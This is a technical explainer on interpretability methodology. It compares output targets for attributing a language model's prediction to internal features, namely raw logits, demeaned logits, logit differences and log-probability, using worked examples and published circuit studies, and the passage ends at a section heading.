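# Choosing the output target when attributing a language model's prediction to its internal features

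## A single logit, raw or measured against the average token

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To say which of its internal features produced a given token, an analyst must first choose the number to be explained, known as the output target. The choice can change which features look important. The most direct output target is the score of the token the model produced. At the end of each step a language model holds one vector $x$, the final normalized state of its residual stream (the running vector to which every layer adds its output). Every token $t$ in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector $u_t$, and the dot product $z_t = u_t \cdot x$ is that token's logit, the raw score that the model afterwards turns into a probability. Since $x$ is a sum of what the separate parts of the network wrote, the logit is a sum as well:

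$$z_t = \sum_k u_t \cdot c_k$$

Here $c_k$ is the vector that component $k$ wrote, scaled by the normalization factor the model used on this prompt. Reading off these terms is called direct logit attribution. A component can be a whole layer, an attention head (a unit that moves information from earlier token positions to later ones) or a feature, which is a learned direction in the model's activations that is active on few inputs. For a feature, $c_k$ is its activation times the direction it writes, with the same scaling.

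Attributing a raw logit measures how far that one score would drop if component $k$ had written nothing to the output and everything else stayed the same. Suppose a model is about to predict "Paris", with four active features, A to D, and a remainder R for the rest of the network. C adds 4 to the Paris logit, A adds 3, B adds 2 and D adds 0. By this measure C matters most, contributing 4 of the 9 points from the four features.

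The technique was first applied to whole layers. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) traces it to the logit lens, introduced in a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who multiplied GPT-2's intermediate states by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens already scored highest. Wendler's tutorial *Direct logit attribution* (2024) derives the algebra for one attention head. The head's output reaches the logits partly by a direct path through the unembedding matrix and partly through whatever later layers compute from it, and the attribution covers only the direct path. The analyst multiplies the head's output by the answer's unembedding vector because that vector produces the answer's logit, so the derivation doesn't require a decision about the target.

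### Why part of every raw logit is arbitrary

The trouble comes from the last step of the computation. The softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Add the same number $a$ to every logit, and

$$\frac{e^{z_t + a}}{\sum_s e^{z_s + a}} = \frac{e^a\, e^{z_t}}{e^a \sum_s e^{z_s}} = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}.$$

The factor $e^a$ cancels, so the probabilities don't change. A Paris logit of 9 therefore can't be converted to a probability without the other logits. Feature C is an extreme case because it adds 4 to the logit of every token in the vocabulary, including Paris. Removing its direct write lowers every logit by 4 and leaves the prediction unchanged. Ranking features by their contribution to the raw Paris logit still puts C first, even though its direct contribution to the prediction is zero.

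The raw scores of all the features are unreliable, not just C's. Adding one fixed vector $v$ to every unembedding vector shifts every logit on a given prompt by the same amount, $v \cdot x$, so the model's probabilities stay the same. But the raw credit of component $k$ changes by $v \cdot c_k$, which differs from one component to the next. If the vectors the features write are linearly independent, we can choose $v$ to shift their credits by any amounts we like. One choice takes C from 4 to 0 and leaves A, B and D unchanged, and another gives D the highest score. Two models can therefore give the same probabilities on every prompt while their raw attributions rank the same features in opposite orders.

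Training does not settle the matter either. The usual loss depends only on the probabilities, and its gradients with respect to all the unembedding vectors sum to zero, so plain gradient descent on the output side never moves their average. (GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in, and there the average does move, but for reasons that have nothing to do with which token is likelier.)

### What the offset did to attributions in GPT-2

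How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the shared offset, which is large in GPT-2. Chen and colleagues report raw target logits of around −100 for tokens that the model considers good continuations. They ran into the problem while comparing methods that score each word of a prompt by its contribution to the prediction. One family of such methods, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from a number at the output and passes it backward through the network by fixed rules, so that the scores at the input add up to the starting number. If that number is a raw logit of −100, the scores of the prompt's tokens must add up to −100.

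They tested the scores on 300 sentences from the Pile, a large public text collection. For each sentence, they cumulatively blanked out the prompt's token embeddings, once starting from the most relevant token and once from the least relevant, and tracked the probability of the target. If the scores are good, the probability should fall sooner when the most relevant tokens are removed first. A sentence counts as faithful when the area between the two curves has the sign this predicts. A random ranking met that criterion on 49% of sentences.

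When the target was the raw logit, the relevance scores summed to a negative number on 99.5% of examples, and AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation built for transformers, was faithful on 6%. Subtracting the mean logit over the vocabulary from the target raised AttnLRP's faithfulness to 99%.

A score of 6% is far below chance, so the raw target reversed the ranking rather than just adding noise to it. To see how this can happen, suppose the target's logit is 10 above the average token's, and two words in the prompt should receive 7 and 3 of those points. If the shared offset is −110 and the propagation rules divide it in the same proportions, the words also receive −77 and −33. Their totals are −70 and −30, which add up to the raw logit of −100, and the more important word now ranks last. Real networks won't split the offset in exactly these proportions, but any rule that sends more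 of it along the most active paths will push the scores toward this reversal.

Others had noticed the problem before. Chen and colleagues cite a comment in the GPT-2 module of LXT, the software library for AttnLRP, that mentions the model's negative logits and recommends explaining the softmax too, "to kick out the negative bias". Chen and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the test's measurements. The original protocol tracks the target's raw logit as tokens are removed, but they tracked its probability because a raw logit can fall while the probability rises.

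The experiment is good evidence against the raw logit but much weaker evidence for any particular replacement. Information Flow Routes, another method in the comparison, was also faithful on 99% of sentences, even though its scores do not depend on the target token. So although the test can detect an inverted ranking, it can hardly distinguish between two reasonable targets. The test also used favourable sentences, keeping only those where the model's top prediction was a content word with a probability of at least 0.1. Without that filter, two thirds of the targets were newlines and punctuation, which become more likely as the context becomes less coherent.

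### Subtracting the average token

The remedy in *Every Component Is a Lookup* is the demeaned logit, a token's logit minus the mean logit over the whole vocabulary. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens,

$$z_t - \bar z = (u_t - \bar u) \cdot x, \qquad \bar z = \frac{1}{V}\sum_s z_s, \qquad \bar u = \frac{1}{V}\sum_s u_s.$$

With the demeaned logit as the target, the credit of component $k$ becomes $(u_t - \bar u) \cdot c_k$, where $\bar u$ is the average unembedding vector. If the same vector $v$ is added to every unembedding vector, it cancels in $u_t - \bar u$. So although the demeaned logit may have other flaws, it doesn't depend on a shift in the weights that has no effect on the model's predictions.

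It also has a second reading, which is more useful for judging it. Moving the target inside the average gives

$$z_t - \bar z = \frac{1}{V}\sum_s (z_t - z_s).$$

The right-hand side is the average logit difference between the target and every token in the vocabulary, including the target itself, whose difference is zero. Demeaned credit therefore measures how much a component raised the logit for Paris relative, on average, to that of a token drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary.

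In the example, the calculation needs only each feature's effect on Paris and its effect on the average token:

| Feature | Effect on Paris | Effect on the average token | Demeaned credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 |

The remainder R raises the average token by 0.75 more than it raises Paris, so its credit is −0.75. The five credits sum to 3, which is the demeaned Paris logit. C had the most credit under the raw logit and now has none. A and B had different credits under the raw logit but now have the same credit, because A raises Paris more than B does but also raises the average token more. D has no effect on the Paris logit, but it now has positive credit because it lowers the average token.

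For a given feature $k$, the correction $\bar u \cdot c_k$ is the same for every target token, so demeaning doesn't change the ranking of tokens by how much the feature promotes them. But the correction varies between features, so demeaning can change the ranking of features for a given token, which is the ranking an analyst needs to trace where a prediction came from.

Attribution graphs, which trace a prediction back through several steps of features, have the subtraction of the average token built in. Their features usually come from transcoders, which are trained sparse substitutes for a model's MLP layers, the layers that process each token position separately. The software freezes the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values on the prompt, so that each feature's direct effect on later features and on the output is linear. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues,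 2025), the Anthropic paper that introduced the current form of these graphs, computes the edge into a node from the vector the source writes, the frozen linear path through the network, and an input vector that belongs to the receiving node. The input vector is the direction a feature reads if the node is a feature, and the output target if it is an output node. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applies the algorithm to Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, gives the output target as the token's unembedding vector "minus the mean unembedding vector". The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which is built around the same algorithm, also accepts other functions of the logits, such as the difference between two tokens' logits.

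The labels on these graphs can mislead because they show a token's probability, while the edges into a demeaned output node divide up the amount by which the token's logit exceeds the average logit. In the interface of Ameisen and colleagues, for example, the output node for an acronym prompt is labeled "dag" with a probability of 0.992. A token's lead over the average could be large even when a strong rival keeps its probability modest.

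Changing the target alters only the edges that end at the output, but it can also change which earlier nodes appear in the final graph, because a full graph is too big to read and the software has to choose which nodes to keep. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges into each node, scale them to sum to 1, and follow all paths back from the output to get each node's influence. If R counts as a single node, the demeaned edges in the example have absolute values that sum to 4.5, which gives A and B a third of the direct influence each, D and R a sixth each, and C none. With the raw logit, C would have the largest share of any feature. Every earlier feature that feeds C would inherit part of that share, so the pruned graph could keep a whole branch explaining why the model raised the logits of its entire vocabulary.

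A single demeaned logit has been enough to find mechanisms. The planning study attributed from the logit of the rhyming word that closed a couplet, for 100 couplets per model, and in the larger models the graphs led back to features at the end of the first line that represent its rhyme sound. Weakening those features and strengthening the ones for a different sound made models of 8 to 14 billion parameters adopt the new rhyme about 40% of the time. For comparison, the same models rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without intervention.

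### Tokens the model would never say

The weakness of the demeaned logit is that $\bar z$ gives every token the same weight, whether it is a plausible next token or a fragment of computer code that the model would never put there. In a vocabulary of fifty thousand or more tokens, nearly all are implausible on any given prompt. D gets credit because it pushes down the logits of implausible tokens, which lowers the average by 0.75 and raises the demeaned logit of Paris by the same amount.

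Features often affect the logits of tokens that have almost no chance of being sampled, and some of these effects look accidental. Ameisen and colleagues describe a feature that plainly serves to make the model say "15", yet the tokens it promotes most include "gag", "duty", "temper" and "dispers". A network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the feature directions overlap and create stray connections. Ameisen and colleagues believe these connections have essentially no effect on behaviour, because "duty" is so unlikely when the feature is active that raising its logit carries little risk of it being sampled. They did not present this as a measurement, but the arithmetic supports it. If "duty" starts with a probability of one in a hundred million, adding 5 to its logit multiplies its odds by about 150, which raises its probability to only about one and a half in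 a million.

Small effects across most of the vocabulary distort demeaned credit, while stray words of this kind barely change it. Twenty such words, each raised by 5, move the average over 50,000 tokens by only 0.002. But suppose a feature lowers the logits of 40,000 of those tokens by 1 and doesn't change the logits of Paris or any of its serious rivals. Its demeaned credit toward Paris is 0.8, more than half of what A or B received. If those 40,000 tokens have a combined probability of 0.001, the feature has raised the probability of Paris by less than a fifth of one percent. It gets the same 0.8 toward London or any other token whose logit it didn't change.

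Subtracting the mean removes the arbitrary offset from a logit but does not turn it into a probability. A footnote in *Every Component Is a Lookup* is therefore too strong when it justifies the subtraction by saying that centred credit measures how far a component raises the target's probability, which is true only in special cases. If the feature just described also adds 0.5 to London's logit when London has a 10% chance, its credit toward Paris remains 0.8 to three decimal places, but the addition lowers the probability of Paris by about 6%.

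A reasonable counterargument is that tokens may be very improbable *because* something suppresses them. Suppose the hypothetical feature lowered the 40,000 tokens by 10 instead of 1, with their combined probability still at 0.001 while it is active. Removing its direct write would increase their weight by a factor of about 22,000 and reduce Paris to roughly a twenty-third of its former probability. The feature is therefore essential to the prediction, and the demeaned logit reflects this by giving it a credit of 8. The obvious fix of weighting each token by the model's current probability would give it a credit of only about 0.01. D's 0.75 doesn't show whether D resembles the mild case or the drastic one, but removing D and measuring the effect would.

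A smaller objection is that the average token depends partly on which tokens the vocabulary includes. Adding a few thousand tokens that the model never produces shifts every demeaned credit, although the probabilities of the old tokens hardly change. This makes demeaned credits awkward to compare between models with different vocabularies, even when both models give the same answer for the same reasons.

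### When a plain logit is enough

The raw logit's defect does no harm in some uses. When an analyst asks which tokens a given feature promotes, the answer is the same with or without the mean. The raw and demeaned logits are also identical in a model whose unembedding vectors average to zero. Anyone can put a model in this form by subtracting $\bar u$ from each unembedding vector once, which changes no probability. An analyst who wants a score that depends only on the target's own unembedding vector also has a reason to leave the mean out, provided the comparison has some other baseline.

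*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) uses a single raw logit as its target. Its method, Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), looks for attention heads that retrieve an answer from a long text when the answer can't simply be copied. For example, the text might link a character called Yuki to the Eiffel Tower, and the question might require the model to get from one to the other. Earlier detectors scored heads by where they attend, but LOCOS scores them by what they write. For each position $j$ in the text, it takes the vector $o_j$ that the head moved from there and projects it on the plain unembedding vector of the correct answer token, $\phi_j = u_y \cdot o_j$. In the paper's illustration, one head puts 30% of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but writes nothing in the direction of "Yuki", while a second puts only 8% there but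 helps produce the answer by adding 1.3 to the Yuki logit.

Gema and colleagues use a positional baseline. They sum $\phi_j$ over the needle, the sentence that holds the answer, and subtract the sum over the rest of the text, rescaled to the same length. A head that raises the logit for "Yuki" by the same amount from every position, for instance because it promotes frequent tokens, scores zero. This subtraction removes what is constant across positions, whereas demeaning removes what is constant across tokens. A head that raised every token's logit equally whenever it attended to the needle, as C does in the example, would therefore score high without affecting the answer.

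The heads it picks matter in practice. Gema and colleagues tested them by ablation, which means disabling components and measuring how the output changes. They replaced each top-ranked head's query vector with an average one, so that its attention no longer targeted anything in particular. On Qwen3-8B, ablating 50 heads this way lowered the score on NoLiMa, a benchmark of such indirect questions, from 0.401 to 0.000. Ablating the 50 heads chosen by the best attention-based detector left the score at 0.292, and ablating random heads made little difference. Simple arithmetic and recall of facts from training survived the same operation. The projection onto the answer also helped identify the heads on Qwen3-8B, where a version that kept the positional contrast but used attention weights in place of $\phi_j$ left the score at 0.148. But on Gemma-3-27B, with 20 heads ablated, the attention-weight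 version did more damage, leaving a score of 0.118 compared with 0.369 for the version with the projection.

Such a result could be circular, because deleting heads that push toward the answer is bound to lower the answer's score. To address this, Gema and colleagues removed the heads at the bottom of their ranking, whose contributions are just as large but come mainly from outside the needle, and performance stayed near the baseline. This helps answer the objection but doesn't settle it, because a head that reads the needle and writes against the answer also ranks at the bottom, and removing such a head wouldn't be expected to hurt performance.

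None of these controls subtracts the mean unembedding vector from the target token's, so they don't show how many heads were selected because they raise the logits of all tokens. The ablations suggest that there are not many such heads among the top 50 on Qwen3-8B, since removing the top 50 would otherwise have had less effect. It is more likely that some selected heads read the needle and promote every name it might contain, which subtracting the mean would not reveal. Personal names are a small part of any vocabulary, so such a head scores almost as well for "Yuki" with the mean subtracted as without. To distinguish it from a head that promotes "Yuki" specifically, the target has to include another name.

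## The difference between two logits

Adding a second name turns the target into a logit difference, which is the logit of the token to be explained minus the logit of an alternative that the analyst picks, known as the foil. For a target token $t$ and a foil $f$,

$$z_t - z_f = (u_t - u_f) \cdot x = \sum_k (u_t - u_f) \cdot c_k.$$

Each component's credit is the amount it added to the target's logit minus the amount it added to the foil's. The subtraction cancels any constant added to every logit, as well as the effect of adding the same vector to every unembedding vector. This removes the arbitrary offset that made raw credits unreliable.

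Unlike the demeaned logit, the logit difference also has an exact meaning in terms of probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

$$\log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_s e^{z_s}.$$

The last term is the same for every token, so it disappears when we subtract the foil's log-probability from the target's:

$$\log p_t - \log p_f = z_t - z_f.$$

The logit difference is exactly the logarithm of the odds $p_t / p_f$. A single log-probability isn't linear in the features because it contains the logarithm of a sum, but that sum cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from the other. With the final normalization factor held fixed, as before, a component with a credit of 2 multiplies the odds of the target against the foil by $e^2$, or about 7.4, regardless of what the other components contribute.

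Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, say they trust the logit difference most when measures of a model's output disagree, partly for this reason. They imagine a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. On every prompt where "John" is repeated and "Mary" is not, the component adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of "Mary". Its effect on the probability of "Mary" could be large or tiny, depending on what the rest of the network contributes to the logits.

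### Two foils for one prediction

In the running example, two natural foils for "Paris" are "London", which is another capital, and "the", which could begin a phrase such as "the city of Paris". The table gives each component's effect on the three logits and its credit under each foil.

| Component | Paris | London | "the" | Paris minus London | Paris minus "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
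| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

When the foil is London, B receives all of the attribution. The odds of Paris against London are 7.4 to 1, and they would be even without B's direct write. When the foil is "the", the odds are about 148 to 1, A and D receive the most attribution, and R's attribution is negative. C receives none under either foil because it raises every logit equally.

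Both columns correctly describe the same activations on the same prompt. One explains why the model chose Paris over London, and the other explains why it named Paris instead of starting with an article. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) applies this kind of subtraction to pairs of inputs instead of pairs of output tokens. It takes the principle that "the foil fixes the answer" from the philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Peter Lipton. The foil, here the token whose logit is subtracted, is part of the question, so an attribution that doesn't name it is incomplete.

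A logit difference gives no credit to a feature that raises both logits equally, however much the prediction depends on it. Feature A makes the model name a capital at all, and without its output the odds of Paris against "the" would drop from 148 to 7.4. Yet with London as the foil, A gets zero, so an analyst who saw only that column couldn't distinguish it from C, which also gets zero but has no direct effect on the prediction.

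Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, found the same dependence on the foil in GPT-2. They scored the words of the prompt rather than internal features, but the choice of output target works the same way. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Explanations of that word alone usually give the most weight to the word just before it, here "from", which is followed by a verb ending in "-ing". When they explained why GPT-2 predicted "barking" rather than "crying", the important word was "dog". For "barking" rather than "walking", it was "stop", which suggests that the dog is doing something unwelcome. All three verbs fit after "from", so its influence largely cancels.

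### Which of two names

Hanna and colleagues describe logit-difference targets for attribution graphs and cite as precedent a study of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave the model unfinished sentences. In one, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, so the missing last word should be "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification, has an obvious foil because the sentence contains exactly one other name. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average and was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time, but the average probability of the right name was only 49%.

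A logit difference of 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the correct name over the wrong one. At those odds, the wrong name gets only one or two percent of the probability, so roughly half goes to tokens that are neither name. The logit difference measures only how strongly the model favors one name over the other, not how likely it is to output either name.

In one control experiment, Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence that mentioned John again. The average logit difference hardly changed, from 3.55 to 3.64, but the average probability of "Mary" rose from 49% to 59%. "John" had too little probability to account for the ten-point rise, so most of it must have come from other tokens.

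To find the attention heads responsible for the choice, they replaced what each head sent directly to the output with what it sent on a matching sentence about three unrelated people. They then recorded how much the logit difference changed. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of these, called name mover heads, attend mainly to the right name and copy it. When given a name to copy, they put it among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, which reduces the difference.

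Wang and colleagues worked backward from the name movers and found a circuit of 26 heads. Earlier heads in the circuit detect which name occurs twice and steer the name movers away from it. When the researchers replaced the activations of all other heads with their averages, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

That figure is a share of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" rather than of its prediction of "Mary". The averages came from sentences with the same grammar but different names, and Wang and colleagues point out that such averages preserve constant information, including the fact that a head is outputting a name. The heads outside the circuit could therefore still make the model expect a name without contributing to the choice between the two. Heimersheim and Nanda count it as an advantage that the logit difference leaves out this expectation, because an analyst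 who wants to know how the model picks the name doesn't want a circuit for "is the next token a name?" mixed in.

In the same study, removing all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Before the removal, two of the eight strongest backup heads had been attending to both names equally and copying both. Such a head can help the model say a name, but the subtraction hides this contribution, so the head's credit under the logit difference is close to zero.

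Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study sparse features in the same model, partly because new findings can be compared with the known circuit.

### Singular or plural

Foils can also come from grammar, since a correct verb or pronoun form usually has an incorrect counterpart. To test whether contrast improves explanations, Yin and Neubig used such pairs from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one word. One example is "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself", where "teenagers" determines which pronoun is correct. For 12 kinds of pairs, they wrote rules to find the word that determines the correct form, then checked how high each explanation ranked it.

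On both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar model, explanations of the difference generally ranked the deciding word higher than explanations of the target alone, which sometimes did no better than random scores. The advantage tended to grow when the deciding word was further from the prediction. So the subtraction removes evidence shared by the two candidate words. The explanations of the target alone weren't necessarily wrong, though. They had to account for everything that made "themselves" likely, including that a pronoun fits there, while the test measured only whether they identified the source of the grammatical agreement.

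Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with a gradient-based explanation of the chosen word, and 65.6% with the contrastive version. For explanations based on erasing each word in turn, the contrastive version raised accuracy from 63.1% to 64.6%. These gains are statistically significant but small, even though choosing between two words is itself a contrastive task.

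*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) traces the logit difference through the layers of the network. Its method, ALTI-Logit, splits the output of each attention layer into the parts that came from each position and projects each part onto the token's unembedding vector. Because a position can hold information from several words, the method estimates the mixture and divides the credit accordingly. If a position adds 10 to a logit and half of its content comes from the word "upon", then "upon" gets 5. To explain why the target's logit is higher than the foil's, ALTI-Logit computes these credits for both tokens and subtracts the foil's from the target's.

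After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 small gives "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%. The natural logarithm of their ratio, 22, is 3.1, which is the logit difference that Ferrando and colleagues report. The model would probably output neither word, but it clearly favors "has". ALTI-Logit attributes this difference to "report", the subject of the verb, even though the plural "Impressionists" is closer. Two gradient-based methods and an erasure method did not identify "report" in this sentence, and their results differed from one another.

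ALTI-Logit and a simpler version that ignores the mixing also ranked the deciding words higher than those three methods did across the grammar tests and the two-names task. All the methods explained the same logit difference, so this result supports the two methods but not the choice of target. More direct evidence about the target is that the deciding words added much less to the logit difference on sentences where GPT-2 XL preferred the wrong form than on sentences it got right. This pattern would be unexpected if the credits were unrelated to how the model chooses.

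### Did the target rise or the foil fall?

A component can increase a logit difference by raising the target's logit or by lowering the foil's, and it gets the same credit either way. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this can produce false positives in activation patching, a technique in which an experimenter runs a model on one prompt while inserting activations saved from another. Suppose the model is completing "The Louvre is in" and the experimenter inserts activations from "The Colosseum is in" to see which ones carry information about the landmark. The logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris" is −5 on the Louvre prompt and +5 on the Colosseum prompt. An insertion that merely damages the model, so that it no longer favours either city, moves the difference to 0. That is halfway from −5 to +5, so the insertion would seem to have transferred half of the knowledge about the Colosseum.

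Their remedy is to look at the two answers separately, but a logit rises or falls only relative to some baseline. For example, D gets a credit of 3 when the foil is "the". Its raw effects are 0 on Paris and −3 on "the", so it seems only to suppress "the". However, D also lowers the average token's logit by 0.75. Relative to that average, it raises Paris by 0.75 and lowers "the" by 2.25. The difference between the two effects is 3 in both cases, but how it is divided between the two answers depends on the baseline. An analyst who reports that a feature "suppresses the foil" should therefore state the baseline.

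This ambiguity affects how to read a result in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (2026). Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues asked models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?", for which "Yes" and "No" are natural foils. They scored each neuron by projecting its output on the "Yes" unembedding vector minus the "No" vector. They describe one Qwen2.5-3B neuron with a strongly positive score as promoting "Yes" and another with a strongly negative score as promoting "No". Different attention heads contribute most to the two neurons, and from this they infer that the circuit splits into a "Yes" branch and a "No" branch. But a neuron that lowers "Yes" and leaves "No" unchanged would also get a negative score. Projecting each neuron on the two vectors separately, with a common baseline, would show whether the "No" branch promotes "No".

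### When there is no obvious foil

Most predictions don't have an obvious foil, such as a second name or an ungrammatical form of the same word. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how often an analyst can find a good one in realistic conditions. The researchers collected 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on four standard benchmarks and tried to explain each as a preference for a wrong token over a right one. The wrong token was the first at which the answer left a correct path. Four language models proposed it, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two of the models agreed.

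Tan and colleagues chose as the foil the highest-ranked alternative token that led to a correct answer when it replaced the wrong token. They also required a logit difference above 1, which means the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the foil's probability. They found such pairs for 17% of the failures on tasks for AI agents, about 20% each on instruction following and coding, and 41% on mathematics. The rates are low partly because the rule excludes a sensible foil if the model is too weak to finish the answer correctly from there.

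Some of the pairs were informative. Qwen3-0.6B, told to write a travel itinerary without commas, wrote a comma where "and" would have obeyed the instruction. The attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against the comma, though it clearly did in the larger Qwen3-4B. On mathematics, a substantial share of the failures remained unexplained, even though clean pairs were most common there. In one, the model had computed $1.0175^{20}$ as far as "1.4" and continued with "0" instead of "1". Tan and colleagues think that explaining such errors requires tracing individual neurons, which their graphs cannot do because they treat each hidden state as a single unit.

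If no better foil is available, an analyst can use the model's second choice, which always exists and is the token that came closest to replacing the target. But the second choice may be a line break or another spelling of the same word, in which case the credits explain a choice of no interest. The analyst can avoid this by checking that the foil would have changed the meaning of the answer.

One can also average over several foils by replacing $u_f$ with the mean of their unembedding vectors. The target is still linear in the features, and averaging over the whole vocabulary gives the demeaned logit. *Contrastive Projection* recommends averaging for its input pairs, using baselines that "share the intended axis but differ on the incidental ones". For output tokens, this means comparing Paris with, for example, London, Madrid and Rome rather than with a mixed group. In the example, averaging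 over London and "the" would give B a credit of 2, A and D 1.5 each, and R −1.5. These credits are hard to read as an answer to either question.

Another experiment by Yin and Neubig suggests that the kind of foil matters more than the particular word. For each of many common target words, they explained why GPT-2 preferred the target to each of 10,000 foils, then grouped the foils whose explanations relied on similar parts of the prompt. Female pronouns of several types formed one group for the target "he", and plural nouns formed one for "page". The target "black" had one group of colours and another of words such as "Asian", "Chinese" and "English". Explanations of "black" against "white" and against "green" are therefore likely to be similar, while an explanation against "Chinese" is likely to differ.

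Attribution graphs can use any of these foils. The output node gets $u_t - u_f$ as its input vector, and the mean unembedding vector cancels, so it doesn't need to be subtracted first. In *circuit-tracer*, the difference can involve more than two tokens. According to Decode Research's *Releases*, the library's change log, users have been able to supply any tokens or any vector of the right size since version 0.4.0 in February 2026. Before that, they could trace back only from the most likely tokens. The choice of foil affects the whole graph. With London as the foil in the example, pruning would remove A and every earlier feature that matters only through A, so the graph would not show how the model came to name a capital.

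Not every contrastive tool subtracts logits. Inseq is a library that scores the words of a prompt, and its tutorial *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* credits Yin and Neubig for the idea of a contrast but subtracts probabilities. If one token is 22 times as likely as the other, the logit difference is 3.1 whether their probabilities are 2.2% and 0.1% or 66% and 3%, but the probability difference is 2.1 percentage points in the first case and 63 in the second.

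### Foils that presuppose the answer

Wang and colleagues chose "John" as the foil, which meant deciding in advance to study how the model chooses between two names, and the circuit they found is for that choice. The finding isn't circular, because they separately checked what the individual heads attend to and copy. But their target could not have revealed how the model comes to expect a name.

In the grammar tests, the researchers specify the word that should get the credit as well as the foil. Ferrando and colleagues left out two of Yin and Neubig's sets of sentences because the model could use a different word to make the same prediction. In "Many people have hidden away", for example, the model could get the plural from "many" as easily as from "people", but the rule counted only "people" as correct. An explanation that correctly credited "many" would have scored badly.

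One safeguard is to choose the foils from the model's behaviour, using a rule fixed before anyone looks at the credits. The second choice and the rule Tan and colleagues used both do this. Yin and Neubig chose half of the word pairs in their study with students by taking the words that GPT-2 most often confuses. They measured how much probability the model gives to word $b$ where the text has $a$, and to $a$ where the text has $b$, and scored the pair by the smaller number. This excludes pairs in which one word is so common that the model gives it high probability everywhere, but rarely gives the other word much probability in its place.

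Another safeguard is to use several foils and report them separately. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had already asked which alternative label a given feature is useful against in text classifiers. In the example, B helps Paris against both London and "the", A and D help only against "the", and C helps against neither. An analyst who reads the table this way doesn't have to guess beforehand which comparison will matter, and can still see A's role even though A gets no credit against London.

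## Log-probability and probability

An analyst who doesn't want to pick foils can let the model weight them. The log-probability of the target compares its logit with those of the whole vocabulary at once, and each rival counts in proportion to its own probability. Training works on the same quantity, since a language model learns by raising the log-probability of the words that actually come next. Written out, it is

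$$\log p_t = u_t \cdot x - \log \sum_s e^{u_s \cdot x}.$$

Only the first term splits into one part per component, so the usual workaround is to replace the curve with its slope at the model's current state. Differentiating the second term multiplies each unembedding vector $u_s$ by $e^{u_s \cdot x}$ and divides by the sum of all the exponentials, and that ratio is the probability $p_s$. The gradient is therefore the target's unembedding vector minus the probability-weighted mean of all the unembedding vectors:

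$$\nabla_x \log p_t = u_t - \sum_s p_s u_s.$$

The credit of component $k$ is the dot product of this gradient with $c_k$, the vector the component wrote. Because the probabilities sum to 1, there are two ways to write it:

$$\Big(u_t - \sum_s p_s u_s\Big) \cdot c_k = \sum_s p_s\,(u_t - u_s) \cdot c_k.$$

The left side is the demeaned credit, except that the mean weights each token by its probability instead of equally, so tokens with near-zero probability hardly count. The right side averages the component's credits under every possible foil, weighted by each foil's probability. A constant added to every logit cancels on both sides.

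Applying this to the example requires the probability of every token. The four tokens in the vocabulary are Paris, London, "the" and "banana", with logits of 9, 7, 4 and 4. The logit for "banana" comes entirely from C. The mean logit is 6, which is the average used for the demeaned credits. The softmax gives Paris 87.0%, London 11.8%, and "the" and "banana" 0.6% each. The table compares each component's gradient credit with the fall in $\log p$ when the analyst removes that component's direct write and leaves everything else unchanged.

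| Component | Gradient credit | Fall in log p on removal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.035 | 0.202 |
| B | 0.259 | 0.603 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.018 | 0.106 |
| R | −0.018 | −0.006 |

B ranks first because it raises Paris relative to London, the only serious competitor. A raises both capitals equally, so it gets credit only for raising Paris relative to tokens such as "the" and "banana". D gets credit for suppressing a competing token, although it adds nothing to the Paris logit. Heimersheim and Nanda list both effects among the drawbacks of log-probability. The analyst can no longer screen out components that favour both candidate answers, and can't tell whether a component raised the answer or lowered its competitors. But an analyst who wants to know why the model predicted "Paris" at all has good reason to count A and D.

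### Credits that don't add up

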